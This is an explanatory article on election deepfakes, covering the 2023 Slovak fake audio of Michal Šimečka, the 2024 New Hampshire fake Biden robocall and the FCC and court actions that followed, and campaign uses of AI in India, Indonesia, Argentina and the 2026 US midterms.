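# Deepfakes in elections: Slovakia 2023, the New Hampshire Biden robocall and later cases

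## The fake recording before Slovakia's election of September 2023

A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes of politicians have appeared in election campaigns around the world since 2023. Some of the people behind them wanted to deceive voters, while others were parties and candidates who published them under their own names. A cheapfake is an older trick that needs no AI, such as cutting a speech in mid-sentence, slowing a video until the speaker sounds drunk, or putting a false caption on a genuine photograph.

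Many political deepfakes are little more than a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A developer first trains a model on recordings of many speakers, so that it learns how voices differ and how written words correspond to sounds. A user then supplies a sample of the target's voice, and the model extracts the features that make it recognisable, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The user can then type a script and get it back in the cloned voice, or speak the lines and have the model convert the recording. Politicians and journalists are easy targets because hours of their speech are online, and the sample can be very short. In March 2024 the American company OpenAI presented a system that, according to the International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, could duplicate a voice from 15 seconds of audio.

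Audio is easier to fake than video and harder to check. A video forger has to get lips, skin, lighting and movement right in every frame, and a viewer may notice a mistake in any of them, while an audio forger only has to get the voice right. The audio forger can also hide flaws in the voice with noise, since listeners expect a secretly taped conversation to sound bad. Fact-checkers can often debunk a doctored photograph by finding the original, but they have no original to look for when the conversation never took place.

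Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on Saturday 30 September 2023. The leading parties were Smer, led by the former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a liberal and pro-European party led by Michal Šimečka.

### Thursday 28 September, hour by hour

The clip that made the election famous lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds. It shows a still photograph of Šimečka and one of Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, while two voices talk and subtitles repeat their words. In the transcript that the International Press Institute published, the voices discuss polling stations in Bratislava, votes from Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová so that nobody could prove it was a bribe. The audio is poor, sentences break off, and replies come after odd pauses. Tódová thought the clip was too stupid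 for anyone to believe until friends told her that university-educated colleagues believed it.

According to metadata preserved by the messaging app Telegram, the video file was created at 10:04 that morning. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former Supreme Court president and justice minister who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, forwarded the clip to his public Telegram channel from a private account named "Gabika Ha". No earlier source is known. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, found that Harabin had forwarded material from the same account 27 times since July 2021, including photographs by someone who must have spent a day with him. He told her that he did not remember sharing the clip, and hung up when she asked whether the account was his wife's.

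The clip reached its largest audience three hours later, when Peter Marček, a former member of parliament with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on two personal Facebook accounts at about 15:00. He wrote that he had no doubt it was real and that Progressive Slovakia was finished. At around 15:20 a Facebook user sent Tódová the link, and her newspaper went to the police. Denník N published a short statement at 15:58 saying the video was a hoax. By then the clip was also spreading on TikTok and through email lists. At 16:41 the police warned on Facebook of manipulated videos and recordings connected with the election.

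The fullest rebuttal came from the news agency AFP, which checks facts in Slovakia for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its checker, Robert Barca, started at 15:45 after experts he knew, not Meta, alerted him to the recording. AFP published his analysis at 21:51, which was quick for this kind of work but nearly ten hours after Harabin's post. Barca told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated audio. He therefore consulted specialists and listed the moments when the speech's intonation and melody were unnatural. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst, agreed that the conversation was fake but could not say whether its makers had dubbed over a recording or generated the speech from a trained model.

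A second fake, which circulated during the same campaign, imitated Šimečka's voice to make him seem to favour a higher tax on beer. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute that AFP flagged it immediately, but that clips blocked on one platform keep circulating on others. The beer fake may have been easier to believe because it didn't involve a conspiracy, but it has attracted far less attention than the first.

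### Election silence and the platforms

Slovak law restricts campaigning and reporting on the campaign during an election silence before voting. In 2023 the silence lasted 48 hours, and the clip appeared just after it began. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the rule a remnant of the era of legacy media. Many accounts of the case suggest that the rule left the lie unanswered.

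The pre-election silence only partly prevented denials of the recording. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip, and officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. Yet Denník N denounced it by name within an hour of Marček's posts, and at 22:47 published a longer piece that included a statement from the Interior Ministry. Šimečka dismissed the recording as a colossal stupidity. The silence mostly weakened the official denials. The police post mentioned neither Šimečka nor Tódová, so a voter who had just heard the clip could easily have read the warning without connecting the two. The silence did not stop Harabin and Marček, because a rule written for broadcasters and parties has little effect on personal accounts. Forgers elsewhere have also used the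 period just before a vote, as with a fake video on the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025.

Daniel Milo, who ran the Interior Ministry's Center for Combating Hybrid Threats, urged the platforms to delete or label the clip. So did the state Council for Media Services, which contacted Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok. The Dial reports that TikTok acted first, in the early afternoon, and that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. The time given for TikTok is doubtful, since the council contacted the platforms about three hours after the clip surfaced and the International Press Institute says it reached TikTok only at 16:00.

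Facebook labelled Marček's posts as false on the same day, but they were still on his profile in November. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) gives as one reason that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only video deepfakes. The clip was a soundtrack over two photographs, so the policy did not apply. According to the same report, a request to remove the clip went unanswered. Telegram, which had refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation, left the clip up.

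### How many people saw it

Harabin's Telegram post drew more than 13,000 views and almost 500 shares. Barca put the total on Facebook at more than 100,000 views. Marček's posts accounted for about 50,000 of those and were reshared 3,236 times. One Instagram post had 30,000 views. Together these make about 143,000 counted views in a country of 5.5 million people.

The true audience was probably larger. The published totals leave out TikTok and YouTube, and nobody counted the copies in closed Telegram groups or the emails, some of which carried a transcript. Milo told The Dial that his centre had caught "just the tip of the iceberg". Meta's monitoring tool CrowdTangle was of little use because it covered pages, public groups and verified profiles, while the clip spread mainly through personal accounts. When Kőváry Sólymos searched it for the last week of September, she found only 20 posts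 about the fake, some of them debunking it.

But a view doesn't mean that the clip persuaded someone. One user can account for several views, some viewers stop after a few seconds, and others see the clip because a friend is mocking it. The Reuters Institute's *Slovakia*, a profile of the country's media, calls the clip the most viral social media post of the campaign. That claim is hard to support, at least when measured by interactions. Marček's posts of the clip, the most successful on Facebook, had fewer than 5,000 interactions, whereas a video in which Fico called Ukrainian soldiers fascists had tens of thousands, according to De Nadal and Jančárik.

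### The question of Russian involvement

On the morning of the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service published a statement by its head, Sergei Naryshkin. He accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure victory for Progressive Slovakia, and named Šimečka. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported the statement at 11:43 Moscow time.

Moscow was one hour ahead of Bratislava, so that was 10:43 in Slovakia, though published accounts disagree. The International Press Institute gives both 9:43 and 10:43, Kőváry Sólymos gives 11:43 as the local time, and The Dial places the statement two hours after Harabin's post. By 10:43 the video file was 39 minutes old. Unless the intelligence service published its own release well before the agency's report, the forger cannot simply have copied the theme from Moscow that morning.

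That leaves coordination or coincidence, and coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. Smer and the far-right party Republika had both campaigned on the danger of a rigged election, and in one survey up to 54 percent of voters feared fraud. The idea of a rigged election was therefore already familiar to anyone who wanted to hurt Šimečka that week.

Milo suspected Russia. "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it," he told The Dial. He was inferring this from motive and method, and he told Denník N that the statement and the clip had similar features but that he could not prove a connection. On the evening of 29 September, Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin, one of the clip's main spreaders, said there were many signs of a rigged election. The interview ties him to Russian state media but does not show who made the clip. The International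 Press Institute concludes that the case clearly shows how Russia conducts its information war, but its own reconstruction does not support so firm a conclusion.

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and damage to the rights of others, according to the International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*. The prosecutor's office rejected it in January 2024 because, Tódová said, it saw no recognisable criminal offence. Women Press Freedom then reported that a prosecutor had decided to investigate after all and that Tódová had testified on 6 March 2024. But after press-freedom groups visited Bratislava in November 2024, Media Freedom Rapid Response's *MFRR Slovakia Mission Report* (2025) stated that the case had "still not been investigated and properly addressed". None of these organisations mentions a charge or a suspect.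 Milo lost his post after Fico returned to power.

### The claim that the clip swung the election

Smer won with 22.9 percent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0 percent. Within days, newspapers were asking whether deepfakes had swung an election for the first time. The Dial stated in an article's subtitle that they had, but acknowledged in the text that nobody can definitively gauge the effect.

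The polls do not support the idea that makes the claim persuasive, which is that Šimečka was ahead and then lost. Fieldwork for six of them ended between 24 and 26 September, before the clip existed.

| Poll | Fieldwork, September 2023 | Smer (%) | Progressive Slovakia (%) | Smer's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMS | 21–24 | 19.4 | 19.7 | −0.3 |
| SANEP | 17–25 | 22.6 | 16.1 | +6.5 |
| Ipsos | 22–25 | 20.6 | 19.8 | +0.8 |
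| AKO | 20–26 | 17.7 | 18.0 | −0.3 |
| Focus | 22–26 | 18.0 | 16.6 | +1.4 |
| Median | 25–26 | 19.8 | 19.3 | +0.5 |
| Focus exit poll | 30 | 21.9 | 23.5 | −1.6 |
| Median exit poll | 30 | 19.1 | 20.0 | −0.9 |
| Official result | 30 | 22.9 | 18.0 | +5.0 |

Smer led in four of the six polls and Progressive Slovakia in two, mostly by margins too small for the polls to measure reliably. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, says Smer came first, as polls had forecast, but by a larger margin than expected.

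Much of the confusion goes back to election night, when two exit polls first showed Progressive Slovakia winning, as The Slovak Spectator reported. Pollsters conducted them on election day, two days after the clip began to spread, so any voters it swayed had already changed their minds. The exit polls were wrong about how people had just voted, which is not evidence that voters changed their minds late. A likelier cause, which De Nadal and Jančárik point to, is that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

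The polls were further off for Smer and Republika than for Progressive Slovakia. Progressive Slovakia averaged a little over 18 percent in the six polls and received just under 18. Smer averaged 19.7 percent and beat that by more than three points, while Republika averaged 7.4 percent and received 4.75. If the clip had driven many voters away from Šimečka, his party's share would probably have dropped. It hardly did, although late gains from undecided voters could have masked some losses.

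Smer received 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a gap of 147,881. Each person who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the clip would have had to move about 73,900 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for Smer's lead. That is roughly half the number of counted views. If the clip worked by persuading Šimečka's supporters to stay at home, 147,881 of them would have had to do so, which is more than the total number of counted views.

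If the counts missed nine in every ten views and every view came from a different voter, the clip would have reached 1.43 million people. One in twenty of them would have had to switch sides to change the result. Only people who had planned to vote for Progressive Slovakia could switch, so if the audience mirrored the electorate, the clip would have had to change the votes of about a quarter of the party's supporters who saw it. The audience surely did not mirror the electorate, because the clip spread from the accounts of two pro-Kremlin politicians.

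The recording could have affected who governed even if its effect was too small to change which party came first. Smer won 42 of the 150 seats, according to the official results in TASR's *Smer-SD Official Winner of General Election, State Commission Confirms*. Fico formed a coalition with Hlas, a party founded by former Smer politicians, which had 27 seats, and the Slovak National Party (SNS), which had 10. Together they had 79 seats, three more than a majority requires. A single party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and SNS passed that threshold by about 18,600 votes. If it had fallen short, its seats would have gone to the other parties, leaving Smer and Hlas with about 73 between them, and Fico would have had to find another partner.

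A shift of 18,600 votes, equal to 13 percent of the counted views, could have changed the government. This is the best argument for treating the clip as a possible cause, but it shows only that a small effect would have been enough. It is no reason to think the clip moved voters to SNS in particular, and the party's 5.6 percent was almost exactly its average in the six polls. The clip might also have deprived Fico of a possible ally if it drew nationalist voters from Republika to Smer, because Republika missed the threshold for parliament by about 7,400 votes.

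The clip could also have helped Fico without costing Šimečka votes. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters behind Fico. Smer outperformed its polls, and turnout, at 68.5 percent, was the highest since 2002. Both facts fit this account, but they fit others equally well. Supporters of smaller nationalist parties may have rallied to the strongest one, or the polls may have missed Smer voters all along. High turnout is unsurprising in a contest over the country's place between Russia and the West. Afifi calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical because data is lacking, so the idea is worth testing but does little to counter the arithmetic.

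De Nadal and Jančárik trace Fico's victory to conditions that existed well before September 2023. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, after a chaotic coalition had collapsed the previous December. More than half believed disinformation narratives about election manipulation, and almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Pro-Kremlin websites had operated in the country since at least 2010. On their account, Fico's message met an existing demand, and the clip is not needed to explain why he won.

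This argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the clip had no effect. Some of the same facts suggest it may have had one, because a public that already expects fraud is more likely to believe a recording of it. De Nadal and Jančárik accept this. They are wary of the reassuring view that few people consume misinformation, since much of the evidence for it comes from countries with higher trust in news and from platforms that researchers can observe.

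Their more original point is that politicians in Slovakia passed the clip on and vouched for it as genuine. This is the reverse of the liar's dividend, often discussed in connection with deepfakes, in which a politician gains an advantage by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. When Kőváry Sólymos asked Marček where he had found the clip, he replied that he received about 300 messages and emails and posted what he liked.

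## The fake Biden calls before New Hampshire's primary of January 2024

Nobody has shown who made the Slovak recording. The next famous case left much more evidence, and its organiser eventually confessed. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a robocall, an automated telephone call that plays a recorded or synthetic message. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's advised them not to vote on Tuesday.

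The primary's status was in dispute. New Hampshire traditionally votes first, but Biden pushed to replace it with another state. His memoir confirms this, according to Rogers (2026) in *New Biden memoir confirms his push to replace NH as leadoff primary*. The national party gave first place to South Carolina and said it would award no delegates based on New Hampshire's result. New Hampshire held its primary in January anyway. Biden kept his name off the ballot, so local supporters asked voters to write it in.

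### From the script to the voters' telephones

Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant, planned the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. Kramer says the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls, and the campaign denied any involvement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later subpoenaed his emails. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes the sequence of events almost hour by hour.

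On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the voice clone with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through the payment app Venmo. Kramer says the magician did not know what the recording was for.

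In the message, the fake Biden, who never gave his name, complained that Republicans wanted Democrats and independents to vote in their primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey". He said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer told investigators that he had put in "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase and got people's attention.

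Kramer also wanted voters to trust the number on their screens, so he used caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a false number. He looked up the write-in campaign's official filings and chose its treasurer's mobile number. The FCC does not name her in its documents, but CyberScoop identifies her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a final sentence in a different voice, telling listeners to phone Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

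Kramer had ordered the calls to start at 18:15. At about 18:17 a man rang Sullivan about a political call he had just received from her number. She received ten more calls from strangers by about 20:00. When she rang one of them back, a woman told her that President Biden had called. The woman asked Sullivan to take her name off the list. On Monday morning Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general.

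The last call went out at 19:12. Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting used, counted 9,581 calls in all. That may be too low, because Lingo Telecom, one of the carriers that took the calls from Life, told the FCC in May 2024 that it alone had handled 13,235 calls displaying Sullivan's number. Lingo sent its figure too late for the FCC to check it before proposing penalties, and the agency's later orders still use 9,581.

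### How investigators traced the calls

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed them, but spoofing only changes the number on the recipient's screen. Each carrier still knows which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces suspicious calls through the networks, found that Lingo was the first carrier to handle many of the calls. Lingo named Life as its customer. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and identified Kramer as the client. The FCC had Life's answers by 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

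The public learned Kramer's name later. On the morning after the calls, he had texted the magician a link to a news story and told him to keep quiet. He also asked him to delete their emails. On 23 February the magician told NBC News what he had done, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

### What Lingo vouched for

American carriers have to authenticate caller ID under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. The first carrier to put a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and uses the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. The signing carrier vouches only for what it knows about the customer and the number, not for what the caller says.

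An A grade means the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. The carrier should give a B if it can identify the customer but has not verified that link. A C is for calls it only passes on, for instance from abroad, without any relationship to the caller.

Lingo gave an A-level attestation to all 3,978 of the calls it first found in its records. It knew Life, a customer of 16 years, but neither Life nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo relied on a one-page tick-box form from July 2021, in which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified the numbers they used. In February Lingo said that a switch had signed the calls inadvertently, but in March it said that Life's form was sufficient verification.

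The FCC replied that a carrier cannot leave all the checking to its customer. Under the definitions above, the calls qualified for a B rating at most. A B rating would not have stopped them automatically, but the FCC argues that the A rating made other carriers less likely to block or flag them.

### The FCC's ruling and its two penalties

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which bans most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The ruling confirmed that the FCC and state attorneys general could use the act against voice clones. It mattered less to this case than its timing suggests, because the act already covered recordings such as Kramer's message. The FCC also did not base either of its penalties on the act, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political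 Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out.

The case against Lingo rested on the FCC's rule that carriers must fully implement STIR/SHAKEN. The agency first sought $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls it had verified. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments, according to Mondaq's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*. Under the settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo admitted that it had relied on Life's certification, its own earlier research on Life and Life's long record as a customer, and had not otherwise checked the number. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) explains that Lingo may now give A-level attestation only to calls from numbers it issued itself, which closes the gap Kramer used at that carrier but not at others.

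The FCC fined Kramer himself $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, applied its usual $1,000 for each, and doubled the sum because Kramer had acted deliberately and done serious harm. It did not have to show that any voter believed the message or that AI was involved, since the violation lies in the false number. Kramer would have broken the same law with a human impressionist, although the FCC counted the cloned voice as a reason for a higher penalty. He never gave a substantive answer to the charge.

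In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to exempt political calls to mobile phones from the consent requirement for artificial voices, including AI-generated ones. Its president argued that the constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a delivery update, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Critics cited the main lesson of the New Hampshire calls, that a misleading message can reach voters days before they vote. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) quotes an FCC spokesperson telling Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the petition.

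### Why a jury acquitted Kramer

New Hampshire charged Kramer under its own election laws with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, for using misleading information to try to deter people from voting, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him of all 22, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

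The defence contested the impersonation charges by arguing that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary and that the message did not name him. A juror could accept that listeners were meant to recognise Biden's voice and still doubt that Kramer had posed as a candidate in the legal sense.

The defence could answer the suppression charges by pointing to the disputed status of the primary. The national party had said that the vote would not count towards delegates, so the call's claim that a vote made a difference in November and "not this Tuesday" was close to the party's own position. This argument does not justify the advice to "save" a vote, which wrongly implied that people had only one to use.

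Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. Some of the evidence supports him. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up", which suggests he wanted the calls to be noticed. But he kept silent for five weeks, told the magician to do the same, and confessed only after the magician had exposed him. He could also have intended both to warn the public and to deceive voters, because showing that voters can be fooled requires fooling some of them. The jury did not have to explain its verdict, so it's impossible to say which argument it accepted.

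### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to register and vote, sued in federal court in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. They brought claims under four laws. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or trying to. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans robocalls without consent. One New Hampshire law requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them, and another forbids misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

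The plaintiffs and Lingo agreed in March 2025 to end the claims against the company. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a judgment in May, and the *Consent Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire cites the same four laws. Kramer never appeared in court. Under federal procedure, a defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged, so the court only had to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation of the law and what he owed.

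In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge calculated damages of $7,500 per voter. Each voter was due $500 under the federal robocall law and a total of $2,000 under the two state laws, and the judge tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Center Square reported that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendations on 21 November 2025, including a permanent injunction that bars Kramer nationwide from using deepfakes in automated election calls without the imitated person's consent and from falsifying caller ID on such calls.

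The civil claims succeeded partly because they required less proof. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the civil plaintiffs needed only to show that their account was more likely than not to be true. Unlike the criminal charges, the civil claims also didn't depend on whether Biden was a candidate or the primary counted, because they concerned the false use of Sullivan's number and calls made without consent.

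But the most important difference may be that Kramer contested the criminal charges and ignored everything else, so neither the FCC nor the federal court had to weigh a defence like the one the jury heard. The finding under the Voting Rights Act is especially weak as a precedent because courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b), and the magistrate judge assumed they can without deciding the point. The damages came entirely from the other three laws.

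Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the three voters and called their lawsuit a publicity stunt. He has also refused to pay the fine. No payment or collection suit has been reported since. The government would have to sue him to collect the $6 million, and he could then present his account to a second jury, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the target of an FCC fine must have the option of a jury trial before the government can enforce the fine. The ruling makes the Justice Department's role in such cases more important, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026).

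### The effect on turnout

The calls did not change the winner. Biden won as a write-in candidate, and his lead over Phillips was several times the number of calls, so he would have won even if every call had kept one of his supporters at home.

The calls may have lowered turnout a little. Neither the FCC nor the federal court estimated how many people stayed at home, because none of the laws they applied required it. There is also little evidence about individual voters. The three voters who sued all realised the call was fake, and all of them voted. The woman who spoke to Sullivan apparently believed Biden had called her, but that doesn't show whether she voted.

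There are reasons to expect a small effect. Kramer's list consisted of Democrats who had voted in the 2020 primary, and habitual primary voters are probably hard to discourage. Many of the calls may have gone to answering machines. News outlets were reporting the fake by Monday morning, a day before the polls opened, and Sullivan spent that day correcting the message. Kramer suggested to investigators that anyone the call offended was probably more motivated to vote.

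A researcher could test the robocall's effect on turnout more directly than the effect of the Slovak recording, because nobody knows who heard that recording. The calling companies had a list of the people they called, and American voter records show who voted, though not for whom. Comparing the people who received the call with similar Democrats who did not would give at least a rough estimate of how many it kept from voting.

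## Campaign use in India, Indonesia, Argentina and the United States

Steve Kramer used another person's telephone number to hide his identity, and nobody has admitted making the Slovak recording. But parties, candidates and political groups also publish deepfakes under their own names. Some show the party's own politicians, living or dead, while others make an opponent appear to say things they never said. Voters know whom to hold responsible for these deepfakes, but they may still not realise that the scene is invented, because they cannot tell from a sponsor's name that AI made the pictures.

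### Parties' own politicians, living and dead

In January 2024, a few months before India's general election, a book launch featured an eight-minute speech by a deepfake of M. Karunanidhi, shown on a large screen. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, had led the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), the governing party of the southern state of Tamil Nadu. A Chennai company, Muonium, trained a speech model on public recordings and recreated him as he was in the 1990s. Local party workers supplied the script, which praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin.

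A label would have added little, since the audience knew that Karunanidhi was dead. Consent is the harder question, because the deepfake showed him endorsing the government of his son Stalin, who became chief minister in 2021, after Karunanidhi's death. The following month, the DMK's main rival released a message in the cloned voice of its own late leader, Jayalalithaa, rather than treating the deepfake as a scandal.

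Indonesia's Golkar party used a deepfake of a more divisive figure, Suharto, who ruled the country for 32 years and died in 2008. Golkar had been his political machine. Before the February 2024 elections, its deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a video in which Suharto urged Indonesians to vote for the party's candidates. Aksa said openly that the video was made with AI, but critics still objected to the party using a dictator to win votes.

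Golkar backed Prabowo Subianto, a former general and Suharto's former son-in-law, for president. His campaign used the image generator Midjourney to turn him into a chubby-cheeked cartoon that appeared on posters across the country. The cartoon is not a deepfake, since nobody would mistake it for real footage of him. Critics said it softened the image of a candidate whom the army had dismissed in 1998 over the abduction of activists. An AI label would not have answered that criticism, because it would have disclosed only how the campaign made the picture.

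Labels on AI-generated messages matter more when the politician is alive and the message sounds personal. In April 2024 Shakti Singh Rathore, a local politician in Ajmer from India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), sat in front of a green screen while Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who ran a synthetic-media company, recorded his face and voice. Jadoun wanted enough material to build a clone that could address some 300,000 potential voters individually. Software for such messages inserts each name from a list into the script, and a model then generates the speech and matches the lips to it. Personalized phone calls work the same way, without the video.

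Rathore had agreed to all this, but the voters he was addressing had not. The method appeals to campaigns because a voter may think the politician spoke to them personally. India's Election Commission told parties in May 2024 to take down deceptive deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, but did not ask them to label synthetic material until January 2025. In the United States, many such calls would be illegal without the recipient's consent, even if the politician had agreed.

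American campaigns have also put their own candidates into invented scenes. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video from the campaign of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, that shows him boxing President Trump. Few viewers could have believed the fight was real.

### Fakes that nobody signed

In April 2024, as voting began in India, two fake videos appeared in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticised Prime Minister Narendra Modi for failing to keep his promises. Both ended with the symbol of the opposition Congress party and an appeal to vote for it. The makers did not label either video as fake. They had put new speech over real footage, which in Singh's case came from an interview in which he praised Modi. Khan said he had never endorsed a party. Both actors complained to the police, and officers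 in Mumbai opened a case against unknown persons.

Nobody has shown that Congress made the videos, but Sujata Paul, a party spokesperson, shared the Singh video on X, where her post drew more than 400,000 views. As in Slovakia, an anonymous fake gained reach and some credibility because a politician shared it.

Another Indian fake was a cheapfake, a clip altered without AI. Someone edited a speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, so that he seemed to promise an end to the quotas that reserve public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. In the original, from 2023, he promised to end a quota for Muslims. Modi told a rally that his opponents were using AI to distort what he, Shah and other leaders had said, and the clip is still sometimes called a deepfake. Delhi police arrested Arun Reddy, who coordinated Congress's social media, in connection with the clip.

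Because Shah spoke the words himself, software that looks for synthetic speech would find none, and a rule that covers only AI would not apply.

An anonymous audio recording circulated in Indonesia in January 2024. In it, Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, seemed to scold Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate his party was backing. Anies's campaign said the audio was fake. Like the Slovak clip, it was presented as a leaked private conversation.

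The fake in Buenos Aires was closer to the New Hampshire robocall, because it told voters what to do with their votes. On the night of 17 May 2025, during the campaign silence before the city's legislative election, accounts sympathetic to President Javier Milei spread a video on X of Mauricio Macri, a former president and the leader of the PRO party. The fake Macri announced that PRO's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and asked her supporters to vote for Milei's candidate, Manuel Adorni. PRO complained to the city's electoral tribunal, which ordered X to remove the posts. Macri blamed Milei's camp, and Milei called him a crybaby. Adorni won, and Lospennato came third.

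In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video styled as a news bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. The Argentine video had also falsely claimed that a candidate had withdrawn, but it relied on the authority of a party leader rather than a newsroom. Connolly had more time to deny the story than the Argentine candidate did, and she won.

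### Attacks on opponents, from Argentina to the American midterms

In Argentina's 2023 presidential election, campaigns had already used AI to attack each other under their own names. Sergio Massa, the economy minister, ran against Javier Milei, a libertarian economist. Massa's campaign generated heroic posters of Massa in the style of Soviet propaganda, while Milei shared an image of Massa as a Chinese communist leader. The pictures were caricatures that hardly anyone could have mistaken for photographs.

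One of the Massa campaign's videos went further, showing Milei explaining how a market in human organs would work, with children as a long-term investment. Milei had described the sale of organs as just another market, but he had not given this speech. The campaign published the video on an account devoted to AI material and wrote in the caption that it had asked AI to help Milei explain the business. The campaign said it meant such work to entertain and make political points, not to deceive. American campaigns offered much the same defence three years later.

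The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has the best count of the American ads. Its researchers follow news reports, search for ads with AI disclaimers and look for synthetic visuals in the ads they already monitor. They use spending estimates for each ad from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm. By May 2026 they had found 33 ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September they had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

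In October, the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) raised the total recorded spending on AI-made ads to $137 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this covered 220 ads through 11 October, and that the group had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the money.

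After the vote on 3 November, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credited it to the journalism institute Poynter, and put the Republican share of the ads at 90 percent. If the 90 percent figure continues the Wesleyan series, it is more likely the Republican share of spending than of ads. To raise the Republican share of ads from 81 to 90 percent, the researchers would have had to add almost 200 ads to their list after 11 October, all of them Republican.

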